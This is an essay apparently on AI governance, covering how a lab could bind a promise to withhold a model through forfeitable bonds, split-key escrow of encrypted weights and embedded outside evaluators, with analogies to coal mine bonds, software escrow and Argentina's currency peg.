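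Hostages can fail too. In *The Hostage Problem*, Friedman recalls how King Stephen of England threatened to kill John Marshal's young son William unless John surrendered. John replied that he still had the hammer and anvil to forge more sons. Stephen had overestimated what William was worth to his father, and he could not bring himself to kill the boy. A lab's bond could fail in the same two ways. The lab might pledge something it can easily replace, such as an outdated model, and a government might hesitate to take billions of dollars from a company it considers a national asset.

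### How large the bond has to be

Let B be the size of the bond, and p the chance that someone proves a breach and the lab actually pays. As before, G is the one-off gain from an early release. R is the value of the trust that the lab would lose for certain. The bond deters a breach if

pB + R ≥ G

For a lab that discounts the future heavily, the earlier figures were $3 billion for G and $2.27 billion for R. R is $0.73 billion less than G, so trust alone would not make that lab keep its promise. If p is 0.6, the bond must be about $1.2 billion to make up the difference. For example, p is 0.6 if there is a 75% chance that the judge rules against the lab and an 80% chance that the ruling survives the appeals.

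If G doubles to $6 billion, the bond must grow fivefold, to about $6.2 billion, because trust covers most of the first $3 billion but none of the increase. The lab should therefore base the bond on the quarter when G is highest.

A large lab could afford either sum. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A bond of $1.2 billion is a little less than one week of that revenue, and $6.2 billion is nearly five weeks. But Anthropic also made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, so the money would have to come from investors' capital rather than profits. The example's G is plausible for a company of this size. If releasing the withheld model raised sales by a fifth for two quarters, and half of the extra revenue remained after computing costs, the gain would be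 about $3.4 billion.

A lab that keeps its promise gets the bond back and loses only the extra return it could have earned by investing the money elsewhere. If the bond is held in Treasury bills that return ten percentage points less than the lab's own projects, a $1.2 billion bond costs the lab about $120 million a year. That is much less than the $1.6 billion a year that trust was worth in the earlier example.

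The rule assumes that everyone notices a breach, which is realistic if the lab puts the model on public sale. If the lab secretly gives the model to extra customers, it loses the bond and the trust only if someone finds out. The condition then becomes p(B + R) ≥ G, where p is the chance that the lab is caught. If p is 0.2, the bond would have to be about $12.7 billion. It may therefore be cheaper to improve the chance of catching the lab than to demand a bigger bond.

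### Designing the bond

*Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* (Dickens, Katz and colleagues, 1989) found that employers rarely ask their staff to post bonds and instead spend substantial sums on monitoring them. Bank of America, for example, was spending about $1 million a year to monitor 3,500 employees in its credit card division. Yet in the simplest economic theory, employers should demand enormous bonds and spend almost nothing on monitoring. The reasons employers rarely use bonds suggest what could go wrong with a lab's bond.

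Courts may refuse to enforce the bond. Dickens and colleagues explain that American and English courts have traditionally struck down contract terms that make someone pay much more than the other side lost. A bond large enough to deter a lab will often look like such a penalty, because its size depends on what the lab would gain by breaking its promise, not on what the other side, such as a hospital, would lose. English courts have been more lenient since a 2015 UK Supreme Court decision, which allows a large payment if it protects a legitimate interest and is not out of all proportion to that interest. A lab might reduce the risk by putting the money in an irrevocable trust that returns it only if the lab keeps its promise. A bond under a statute would be safer still, but Congress would have to pass the statute.

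The person who can declare a bond forfeit has power over whoever posted it. Dickens and colleagues point out that this is true even if the money goes to charity, as baseball players' fines do to keep teams from profiting. An employer could still threaten to forfeit a worker's bond unless the worker accepts lower pay. An official who can take $6 billion from a lab could also ask it for cheap access to its models, or for help with a favoured project. A small panel of arbitrators, chosen in advance and paid the same whatever they decide, would have less reason to make such demands. Their hearings should also have a deadline, since a lab could otherwise keep its money for years by appealing.

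The bond should be held by someone other than the lab or the panel, such as a custodian bank that can pay out only on the panel's order. *Why Explicit Performance Bonds Are Absent from Employment Contracts* (Arvan and Esfahani, 1993) models an employer that collects bonds from its workers. The employer's gain from stealing the bonds grows with every worker it hires, but the value of staying honest has a limit, so at some point it does better to steal. By the time a court acts, the employer may have spent the money. An industry body that held bonds from every frontier lab in its own account would face the same temptation.

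Treasury bills are a suitable asset for a one-year promise. The lab's own shares would gain value if the lab prospered, but they could become worthless if it went bankrupt. A lab could also pledge computer chips and keep using them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) suggests this for the United States, which could house AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. For a lab, this would be cheaper than leaving money idle, but chips lose value as better ones appear, and seizing them might cut off innocent customers.

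The penalty should be smaller for small breaches than for large ones. The lab could lose $50 million for each partner above the limit, for instance, and the whole bond for general release. If it lost everything for admitting one partner too many, the bond would give it no further reason not to sell the model to everyone. A panel may also refuse to take billions for a minor breach, just as managers hesitate to impose punishments that seem unfair. Theft of the weights is a harder case. Forfeiting the bond after any theft would give the lab a strong reason to protect the weights, but a foreign spy agency could then cost it billions by stealing them. It may be fairer to take the bond only if the lab failed to maintain the security it had promised.

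The forfeited bond should not go to anyone who could provoke a breach. A rival that stood to receive $6 billion might release its own model to put pressure on the lab to do the same. One of the lab's partners might invite the lab to break the limits on access and then report the breach. A fund that pays for security repairs at hospitals and water companies would help the people whom an early release endangers, and those people have little influence over the lab. The fund's managers should have no part in deciding whether the bond is forfeited.

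Finally, the bond needs an expiry date. Patell and Guest consider this a serious problem for states, because a state could wait until it gets its assets back and then attack. A lab that has promised only to withhold a model for a year is free to release it afterwards, so the custodian can return the money. It should do so some months after the year ends, to allow time for hidden breaches to come to light.

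The lab should leave the full bond in place until the promise ends rather than take it back gradually, because the gain from breaking the promise could fall and then rise again. If the gain started at $3 billion for a twelve-month promise and were proportional to the months left, it would be less than $2.27 billion after about three months, and trust alone would then be enough. But if a rival's launch in month six doubled the gain, it would be back at $3 billion.

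A clause for Model X could read:

"Before this promise takes effect, we will place $6.2 billion in Treasury bills with the custodian. If the panel finds that we have put Model X on general release in breach of this promise, the custodian will pay the full amount to the repair fund within 30 days. We will lose $50 million for each partner above the limit. The custodian will return the rest six months after the promise ends."

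### What happened to mine-reclamation bonds

Since 1977, US federal law has required coal companies to post a bond of this kind before they start digging. Without a bond, a company that had sold its coal could save money by leaving the land unrestored. The bond should be large enough for the regulator to finish the restoration if the company doesn't. The regulator returns it in stages as the company refills the pit and replants the land.

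Bonds can change what companies do. Judson Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied oil and gas producers in Texas after the state made them post bonds. Many small producers left the business, often selling their wells to larger companies with better environmental records, and those that stayed did less damage. But a bond may not provide enough money, as has happened in the coal industry.

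The largest mistake in coal mine bonding was letting financially strong companies guarantee their own bonds. Under this practice, called self-bonding, companies promised to pay without setting money aside or finding an insurer. The US Government Accountability Office (2018), in *Coal Mine Reclamation*, reported that three of the largest coal companies, which together had about $2 billion in self-bonds, went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. One of them, Alpha Natural Resources, had $411 million in self-bonds in Wyoming, where the regulator agreed to a priority claim of $61 million. The companies later replaced their self-bonds, so the public avoided the worst losses, but the Accountability Office still advised Congress to consider ending the practice. An AI lab with large debts and no operating profit should not guarantee its own bond either.

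Many bonds were also too small. The environmental group Appalachian Voices (2021) estimated in *Repairing the Damage* that restoring mines in seven eastern states would cost $7.5 billion to $9.8 billion, while the available bonds came to about $3.8 billion. The group campaigns against coal and may have overestimated the cost, but the bonds would be sufficient only if the true cost were about half its lower estimate. Regulators set the amounts mine by mine, and companies have an incentive to argue for a low estimate, just as a lab would have an incentive to argue for a low G.

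Regulators may also be afraid to collect a bond. When ERP Environmental Fund collapsed in 2020, leaving more than 100 mining permits in West Virginia, the state asked a court to appoint someone to run the company. The state feared that revoking all the permits would overwhelm its own reclamation fund. A lab's bond avoids this particular problem, since the panel does not have to restore anything with the money.

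No AI developer is known to have posted a bond behind a promise to withhold a model, and nobody seems to have published a detailed proposal for one, though some proposals come close. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has argued for compulsory liability insurance and for punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller accident that could have been a catastrophe. He and Daniel Reti have also proposed catastrophe bonds, whose buyers would lose their money if an AI disaster occurred. Under these proposals, someone pays when AI causes harm, whereas a lab that had posted a bond would lose it by releasing the model, even if the release turned out to be harmless.

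### Losses that a lab already faces

A lab that has posted no bond still risks its reputation if it breaks a promise. Akerlof and Katz (1989), in *Workers' Trust Funds and the Logic of Wage Profiles*, use the term "trust fund" for what workers would lose if their employer dismissed them for shirking, such as the higher pay that comes with seniority. They show that a trust fund is not a perfect substitute for a bond paid on the first day, because workers build up seniority slowly and new ones have little to lose. Reputation has the same weakness, since a young lab making its first promise has little trust to lose, though its model may be as dangerous as any other lab's.

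A lab would lose more by breaking its promise if staff resigned over it. If 100 researchers left and each departure cost the lab $10 million, it would lose $1 billion, enough to cover the $0.73 billion shortfall in the example. This loss would not depend on a panel or court acting. But researchers who resign may forfeit shares just as the release makes those shares more valuable. In the one large staff revolt so far, at OpenAI in 2023, employees were defending the chief executive against the board.

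Since its stock market listing in November 2026, Anthropic has been exposed to lawsuits under American securities law, which lets investors sue a company that misleads them about something important. This is a weak bond for a promise to withhold a model, because investors normally have to show that the statement was false or misleading when the company made it. A sincere promise made in April does not become a lie if executives break it in September. Investors also have to show that they lost money, and an early release might well raise the share price. The law is more useful against a lab that says it is withholding a model while secretly selling access.

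As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated public purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. In a listed company, Delaware law lets stockholders with at least $2 million in shares sue over that balance, but it gives wide protection to directors who make an informed decision without a conflict of interest. A hospital that relied on the promise could not bring such a case unless it owned enough shares.

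Under consumer-protection law, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. This shows that a lab's public claims about safety can have legal consequences, though an investigation is not a finding that anyone broke the law.

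The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception under its general powers, but it can obtain an order against the company and seek penalties if the company violates that order. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, close to the larger bond in the example, for violating a 2012 privacy order. Breaking a release promise written into such an order could therefore lead to a large penalty. However, the FTC uses these orders to settle suspected violations, not to help companies make promises. Facebook's penalty also came more than a year after the scandal that led to it. With a similar delay, a penalty for breaking a twelve-month promise would come after the promise had expired.

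### Four kinds of costly signal

A bond is one of several ways to show that a promise is serious by accepting a cost. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described four such ways in its 2023 study *Decoding Intentions*, drawing on research into how states signal to each other. The table applies them to a lab.

| Kind of signal | When the lab pays | Example | Effect on the gain from a breach |
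|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks the promise | A public promise with a date | Reduces it by the value of the lost trust |
| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | Building a test facility for outsiders | None |
| Installment cost | Over time, whatever it does later | Yearly fees for outside verification | None |
| Reducible cost | At once, but it recovers the money by keeping the promise | A bond | Reduces it by the expected loss of the bond |

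Patell and Guest use a game to show why the last column matters. A state may be restrained or aggressive, and its rival does not know which. The state sends a signal that lowers its own payoff by m, and the rival decides whether to attack before the state becomes too powerful. If the rival waits, the state later chooses whether to exploit its power. An aggressive state would gain V by doing so.

If m is a sunk cost, an aggressive state gets V − m if it exploits its power and −m if it doesn't. It loses m either way, so it exploits its power. It also gains more than a restrained state from persuading its rival to wait, so it will readily incur m to send the same signal. If m is a reducible cost, the aggressive state still gets V − m by exploiting its power, but it gets zero by holding back, because it recovers m. It therefore holds back if m is at least V, which is the sizing rule for a bond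 with p = 1 and R = 0.

In the basic version of this game, both types of state post the bond, so it does not reveal which type a state is. It works by deterring the aggressive type from acting aggressively. A lab's bond can reveal more, because a lab that does not want to post one can decline to make the promise without being attacked by a rival. If a lab makes the promise but refuses to post a bond it can afford, outsiders have some reason to suspect that it wants to remain free to release the model.

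#### The delayed first Claude

The best-known costly signal from an AI lab is Anthropic's decision to hold back its first chatbot. Anthropic had an early version of Claude before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but did not release Claude until another company had put out a similarly capable product. In a study, CSET interpreted the lost revenue as an installment cost and thought accepting it made Anthropic's commitment to safety more credible. The study contrasted this with OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4's risks. Researchers liked the report, but ChatGPT had already pushed competitors to hurry, and Google had created a "green lane" to approve its products faster. Helen Toner, one of the study's three authors, was on OpenAI's board at the time.

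Dario Amodei gave a similar account on a podcast in February 2026. According to NDTV, he said Anthropic had feared starting an arms race that would leave too little time to build such systems safely. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* reports that he also said the company lost the lead in consumer AI because of the delay.

Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude in 2022 is weaker evidence of its character than later revenue figures suggest. ChatGPT's success surprised almost everyone, including OpenAI, so an opportunistic lab might also have kept an unfinished chatbot to itself. The decision may not have slowed the AI race much either, if people at OpenAI already knew what Claude could do. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* notes that companies may think about the costs of a signal differently from governments, and that not all signals are intentional.

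It is also doubtful that Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude was an installment cost, which Patell and Guest define as one that the sender pays whatever it does later. Anthropic could have stopped losing revenue on any day by releasing Claude. The delay was more like a series of sunk costs. Each month showed that Anthropic had been willing to wait so far, but the money it had already lost gave it no reason to wait another month, and it had not promised to. The delay is a good reason to think that Anthropic cared about a race in 2022, but it gave the company nothing more to lose if it broke its promises in 2026.

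### When the stakes outgrow the bond

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival, even if powerful AI let it do so easily. That promise is much larger than a lab's, but they identify two problems that also affect labs. One, the "power shift" problem, is that the penalty has to deter a future country that may be far richer and stronger than the one that accepted it. If AI brings very rapid growth, a sum that would hurt today could become trivial. A dominant country might also care less about its reputation, or take its assets back by force.

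A lab's stakes can grow quickly too. Anthropic's revenue rose by about 47% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune. If G grew at that rate from $3 billion, it would reach about $6.5 billion in two quarters. If R, the value of trust, stayed the same, the bond would have to grow from $1.2 billion to about $7 billion. If R grew at the same rate as G, a bond of $2.6 billion would be enough, which is still more than twice the original.

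Patell and Guest suggest increasing the bond as the economy grows, or pledging things that AI would not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. A lab could add to its bond each quarter in line with its revenue. It would have to commit to this at the start, because the top-ups would become due just when it most wanted to stop paying them. The custodian could treat a missed payment as a breach, but the lab would then lose only what it had already paid in.

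The "type shift" problem is that the people who make a promise may change their minds or be replaced. Patell and Guest suppose that a restrained state might become aggressive before it has to keep its promise. Its rival will then refrain from attacking only if the chance of such a change is no greater than c/H, where c is the harm the rival would suffer from a war and H is the harm it would suffer if the state exploited its power. A hospital can use the same rule. If hurrying its repairs would cost $1 million, and an attack before they are finished would cost $20 million, it should rely on the lab's promise only if it puts the chance of such an attack at 5% or less.

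Changes in leadership weaken sunk and installment costs more than they weaken a bond. Anthropic's delay in 2022 is evidence about the people who ran the company then, whereas a bond would cost their successors money too. But the bond may not be large enough to deter those successors. If new executives valued the company's reputation half as much, R would fall to about $1.1 billion and the bond would have to be about $3.1 billion. A lab should therefore set a bond large enough to deter less scrupulous leaders, though its current leaders may find that insulting.

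These problems are milder for a lab than for a superpower. A company remains subject to courts and cannot easily seize money from a custodian bank, and a one-year promise leaves less time for its power or leaders to change. Patell and Guest also point out that reassurance may not need to last forever if rivals expect to catch up. But a lab that expected a release to put it permanently ahead would forfeit almost any bond it could afford to post, and outsiders could rely on its promise only if someone had removed its ability to release the model.

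## Putting the model in third-party escrow

A lab that puts a model in escrow hands the weights to a third party, which may return them only on agreed conditions. If this works, the lab can't release the model even if it is willing to accept the penalty for doing so. Companies have long used software escrow for almost the opposite purpose, which is to give customers access to source code if the vendor goes out of business.

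### How software escrow works

A company that buys a program usually gets a working copy without the source code needed to repair it. If the supplier goes bankrupt, nobody can fix the program. To guard against this, the supplier (the depositor) gives a copy of the source code to an escrow agent, who passes it to the customer (the beneficiary) if the supplier fails. The supplier and the customer negotiate which events will trigger the handover, known as release events. VITA's *Source code escrow*, guidance from Virginia's state technology agency, gives the example of a supplier failing to perform any obligation under the contract.

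An incomplete or outdated deposit may be useless. The sample clause in Vaquill AI's *Source code escrow* requires the supplier to include build instructions and a list of the software its program depends on, and to update the deposit within 30 days of each release. The customer can pay the escrow agent to check that the code still compiles into the current product. When the supplier runs the program on its own cloud accounts, the code alone won't keep the service running, so Escrow London's *SaaS Escrow Single Beneficiary Agreement Template* adds the login credentials to the deposit.

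In a typical dispute, the customer tells the escrow agent that a release event has occurred, and the supplier has a week or two to object. If the supplier objects, the agent keeps the code until an arbitrator or court decides. The delay hurts the customer, whose software may be failing in the meantime.

### When the depositor is the one to restrain

In software escrow, the supplier keeps a copy of the code and goes on selling the program. Escrow of a withheld model achieves nothing if the lab keeps a usable copy, so someone has to check both what the lab has deposited and what it still has.

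Bankruptcy is the classic reason to release source code from escrow, but a bankrupt lab's creditors would want to sell the weights to the highest bidder. The contract therefore has to keep the model locked if the lab fails, probably by placing the key in a trust that creditors cannot reach. Delay also does less harm than it does with source code. While custodians argue over whether a release condition has been met, the lab loses sales but defenders are no worse off than before, so a custodian in doubt should keep the model locked.

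The beneficiary's role is the hardest part of software escrow to adapt. In software escrow, the customer wants the code and will fight for it. Here the beneficiaries are hospitals, banks and others who want nobody to get the weights, and most of them will never hear of the contract. If the lab and the custodians are the only parties, they can cancel it whenever they all agree. A body that represents the beneficiaries should therefore also be a party, with the right to refuse any change.

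### Locking the weights

The lab first encrypts the weights, scrambling them with a secret number nearly 80 digits long, called a key. Nobody can use the encrypted file without the key, so the custodians need to guard only the key. A sealed device should generate it while the custodians watch, because a lab that made the key on its own computers could keep a copy.

A single custodian might lose the key or sell it. Giving five custodians a full copy each makes loss less likely but theft more likely. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) shows how to split a key into n pieces so that any k of them can rebuild it, while k − 1 reveal nothing about it. Doing the same with mechanical locks quickly becomes impractical, since a cabinet that any six of eleven scientists can open needs 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys.

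Shamir's method makes the secret the height at which a curve crosses the vertical axis. If the secret is 7 and any three of five custodians should be able to recover it, whoever splits the secret picks a random curve of the form y = 7 + bx + cx², for example with b = 3 and c = 2. Its heights at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72, and each custodian gets one of these points. Only one such curve passes through any three points, so three custodians can work out where it crosses the axis. The first three would calculate 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7. Two custodians can't recover the secret, because curves that cross the axis at many different heights fit their two points. In real use the arithmetic wraps around at a large prime number, as hours do on a clock, which makes every possible secret equally likely to anyone with too few points.

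IANA, which manages the top level of the internet's address directory, already uses an arrangement of this kind. It has a master key that lets computers check that the directory is genuine. Under its *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), seven people from outside the organisations that run the system hold pieces of a second key, which protects the master key's backups. Any five of them can rebuild the second key, and all seven must prove once a year that they still have their pieces.

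Once the custodians have their pieces, the lab has to destroy or account for every other copy of the weights. These may include backups, versions saved during training, and copies on cloud companies' servers. If IANA loses track of a device carrying one of its new keys between sites, it treats the key as compromised and never uses it. A lab should likewise not announce an escrow until it has traced every copy it knows of.

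A custodian votes for release by handing over a piece. Most custodians will know little about AI, so they should vote on whether the named tester has certified a condition in the annex, and leave the tester to judge whether the model is safe. Custodians should have no stake in the release, for the same reasons that trustees should have none.

The custodians also need practice, since people forget passwords and change jobs. IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* lists about four ceremonies a year where trusted outsiders help operate the master key. A lab's custodians should rehearse with a dummy model and a separate key, because rebuilding the real key puts the whole secret in one place. When a custodian leaves, the others can draw a new curve through the same secret and issue new pieces. A thief can't combine an old piece with new ones, but the old pieces still work together, so the custodians must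 destroy them.

### How many custodians must agree

Suppose each of five custodians has a 5% chance, during the promise, of wrongly giving up its piece. Suppose each also has a 5% chance of losing its piece or being unable to produce it when a release is due. If these failures are independent, the chance of wrongful release under a 3-of-5 rule is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

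The chance of lockout, where nobody can recover the model, is the same, because losing three of the five pieces leaves only two, which is too few. The other rules lower one risk but raise the other.

| Pieces needed | Chance of wrongful release | Chance of lockout |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 23% |

Requiring four pieces instead of three makes sense if a wrongful release would do more than about 19 times as much harm as a lockout. This is easy to believe for a dangerous model, because nobody can undo a wrongful release, while a lockout mainly means the lab has to pay to train the model again.

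The 5-of-5 rule gives a lab nearly a one-in-four chance of losing its model, and so a strong reason to hide a spare copy, even though the rule looks the safest against release. Even experts can underestimate this risk of lockout. In *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, Schneier (2025) reports that an association of cryptographers required all three of its election trustees to help decrypt the votes. One trustee lost his key, so nobody could learn the result. The association decided to rerun the election with a 2-of-3 rule, although two trustees could then collude. If each trustee has a 5% chance of failing, the change cuts the chance of lockout from about 14% to 0.7%.

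All these figures hold only if the custodians fail independently. If there is also a 1% chance of one event that exposes every piece, such as a flaw in software that all five custodians use, the chance of wrongful release under the 3-of-5 rule rises to about 1.1%, nearly ten times as high. IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2020) also assumes that 5% of trusted people are dishonest, and sets a target of less than one in a million for the chance of successful collusion. The chance that five of seven backup holders are dishonest is about six in a million, which is above that target, so reaching the encrypted backup also requires people in three staff roles.

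Ronin, a cryptocurrency network, shows how key holders can lose their independence without anyone intending it. Moving money out of the network took five of nine keys. If each key had an independent 5% chance of being stolen, the chance of losing at least five would have been about one in 30,000. But according to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), one company, Sky Mavis, held four of the keys. A fifth key holder had also let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf during a busy period in 2021, and nobody revoked this access when the arrangement ended. In March 2022, attackers who got into Sky Mavis's systems could therefore use five keys, and they took cryptocurrency worth roughly $600 million. Nobody at Ronin noticed until six days later, when a user couldn't withdraw money.

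A government could also compromise several custodians at once, since one court order could reach all those in its country. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), which proposes splitting keys to the identities behind AI agents in China, acknowledges that the state would in practice appoint the key holders, so their independence would be "institutional, not mathematical". Under a 3-of-5 rule with no more than two custodians in any country, no single government could unlock the model or block a release. However, American export rules might prevent a lab from sending pieces of the key abroad.

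### What a lock on one model leaves open

Nobody can prove that a lab has no other copy. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that many people end up with access to a large model's weights because so many teams help build it. Auditors can search the lab's servers, and staff can swear they have kept nothing, but this only makes a hidden copy less likely.

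The lab can also train the model again, because it still has the data, the code and the chips. Escrow therefore only makes an early release slower and more expensive. Suppose the lab would gain $3 billion by releasing the model early, but retraining would cost $0.5 billion and take three months, and the delay would reduce the gain by $1 billion. The remaining $1.5 billion is less than the $2.27 billion of trust it would lose in the earlier example, so it keeps its promise without a bond. But a lab that expected a permanent lead would accept the three-month delay. Escrow also doesn't stop the lab from training a stronger successor, though the wording of the promise may rule out releasing one.

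Internal use is the most awkward problem for escrow. To run the model in the ordinary way, staff need readable weights on the lab's own computers, and a lab with readable weights can release them. A lab that uses a withheld model to speed up its research, as Anthropic appears to with Model 2, would lose much of the model's value by putting it in escrow. A lab would accept escrow much more readily for a model it has finished testing and doesn't need.

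Patell and Guest discuss a stronger form of the same idea, called a foreclosure guarantee. The United States would make itself unable to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, for example by building systems that lack the necessary abilities or reliably refuse to help. This would completely reassure countries that were sure of the guarantee, but they would need to believe both that the known systems had these limits and that no secret ones existed. Ruling out secret systems might require tracking large amounts of computing power inside the United States.

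A limited system might also help build an unlimited successor. One could try to make every generation refuse to build a successor without the same limits, but Patell and Guest think this would be extremely difficult. They also think it would be risky, because people might then be unable to correct a system with bad goals. A lab's escrow is more modest because it locks a model without having to change what the model can do, but it has the same problems with hidden copies and successors.

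Patell and Guest use "escrow" to mean a deposit of money or chips that a country would forfeit, much like a bond, not the AI system. One of their ideas also applies to weights. The holder could destroy the deposit at the first sign of a breach to stop a powerful country from seizing it back. Similarly, under a 3-of-5 rule, any three custodians could make the key unrecoverable by destroying their pieces. Patell and Guest regard all these mechanisms as speculative and doubt that the United States would accept them today.

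### Deletion and locked hardware

A lab could delete the model instead. That leaves nothing to steal and no custodians to corrupt, but deletion is no easier to verify than escrow, and the lab can still retrain the model. Deletion also gives up a model that might become safe to use once safeguards improve. Some labs have promised to keep their models. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. That commitment doesn't rule out escrow, but it makes deleting a model like Model 2 difficult.

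Hardware can limit where the weights run. Some chips have a protected area, called a secure enclave, that decrypts data without letting the computer's owner read it. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes Nvidia's H100 as the first graphics processor with this feature, and also describes a company, Taalas, that builds a model's weights permanently into its chips. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024) describes models trained to give correct answers only on a device containing a secret key. However, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) names scale as a practical obstacle to tying large models to particular hardware.

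If the lab holds the key to such hardware, the lock can stop thieves and employees but not the lab's executives. Patell and Guest note a similar limit in the coded locks on nuclear weapons, which stop an individual from firing without authority but don't restrain the military as a whole. An outsider therefore has to hold the key. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes "model locking", in which chips would encrypt the weights during training, so the lab would never have a readable copy to hide. An oversight body, or several parties acting together, would hold the decryption key. This is the best solution so far to hidden copies, but it would require new chips and a law making labs use them.

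Even then, a lab allowed to run the model on approved chips could sell the model's answers to the public without moving the weights. The lock would have to control who may use the model as well as where it runs.

| Option | Main gap | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weights with a split key | Hidden copies and retraining | The parts are in everyday use elsewhere, but no lab is known to have used them to bind itself |
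| Deletion | The same, and the lab cannot reverse it | Possible now |
| Secure enclave with an outside key holder | The lab may keep another copy | Available on some chips, with small trials of shared control |
| Chips that lock weights from training onwards | Misuse by the lab itself | Proposal |

One of those trials involved Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute) and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), the institute tested an Anthropic model on biology questions inside an enclave, which kept the weights hidden from the institute and the questions hidden from Anthropic. The test took less than two hours to run, though the largest models would need a bigger setup.

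### Theft and lost defensive uses

Escrow adds a risk of theft if the lab keeps its own copies, because thieves can then target either the lab or the custodians. If the lab gives up its copies, the risk may fall, depending on how well it guarded them. The 5% failure rate is probably too low for a custodian that a spy agency has targeted. If the rate were 30% for each custodian, the agency would get at least three of the five pieces about 16% of the time but at least four only about 3% of the time, which is another reason to require four.

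The loss of defensive uses is probably the more serious objection in practice. If Anthropic had put Mythos Preview in escrow in April 2026, its partners could not have used it to get a head start on attackers in finding flaws. A third party could run the model for them in an enclave, as in the British trial, but the third party would then be operating a live service that attackers could probe every day.

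For Model X, a full escrow would replace the clauses that let staff and partners use the model. The new clause could read:

"While this promise lasts, we will keep no usable copy of Model X. Five named custodians each hold one piece of its key, and any four can rebuild it. They will do so only when the promise ends or if the tester certifies that a condition in the annex has occurred. The defenders' representative must agree to any change to these terms."

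A lab that wants defenders to use X should keep the earlier clauses, and rely on the trustees and the bond.

### Argentina's convertibility law

A commitment can hold for years and still fail if someone under pressure has the power to undo it. Argentina's convertibility law, which took effect in April 1991, pegged the currency to the US dollar, from 1992 at one peso to one dollar, and required the central bank to back the money it issued with foreign reserves. Prices had risen by more than 1,000% in each of the two previous years, and few people would have believed an announcement alone. Because the exchange rate was set by statute, neither the president nor the central bank could change it without Congress.

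The law worked well at first, and inflation fell below 5% within about three years. People came to rely on the exchange rate so heavily that most bank deposits and loans were in dollars. A borrower who earned pesos and owed dollars would be ruined if the peso fell, but the law made such a fall seem impossible.

A recession began in 1998, and Brazil, a major trading partner, let its currency fall in January 1999. Argentina could not legally do the same. As doubts grew in 2001, depositors withdrew their money, and Congress passed another law declaring deposits untouchable. A few months later the government limited cash withdrawals to 250 pesos a week. Riots followed, the president resigned, and the country stopped paying much of its debt. In January 2002 Congress ended the fixed rate. By the middle of the year a dollar cost nearly four pesos, and the economy shrank by about 11% that year.

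Britain abandoned a weaker promise about its currency in 1992, and its economy recovered fairly quickly. Argentina suffered far more, partly because its stronger promise had persuaded people to sign contracts that made sense only if the promise never failed. The members of Congress who had the power to undo that promise also answered to voters who were losing their jobs because of it.

Escrow could mislead defenders in the same way. A hospital that would hurry its repairs after an ordinary promise may slow down when it hears that the model is in escrow. Before it plans those repairs, it should know whether a court, a government or a renegotiated contract could release the model. The lab should publish a list of everyone who could release the model or change the escrow terms, and how quickly each could act. It should also require 90 days' public notice of any change to the custodians' contract,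 though it cannot make a government wait that long.

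## Checking compliance and reading the signs of drift

Even if a lab has backed its promise with bonds, trustees or custodians, outsiders still need to check whether it is keeping that promise. General release is easy to detect, because anyone can buy access and run the annex tests the same day. Other breaches happen out of sight. Staff may use the model for work that the promise rules out, or the lab may admit more partners than the cap allows. It may also train a successor on the model's outputs, which might leave no trace that a customer would notice.

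Better checking would also reduce the bond a lab has to post. In the earlier example, where a secret breach had a one-in-five chance of detection, the bond came to about $12.7 billion.

### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised that Anthropic would give "ongoing, employee-like access" to outside evaluators embedded in the company. They would check whether Anthropic was following its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. He called this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. According to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026), the access would be permanent and would match that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, and the evaluators could publish their findings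 without the company's editorial control.

Anthropic began doing this within five weeks. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had started receiving this access. SecureBio and Accenture were also working as evaluators, and Anthropic was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace.

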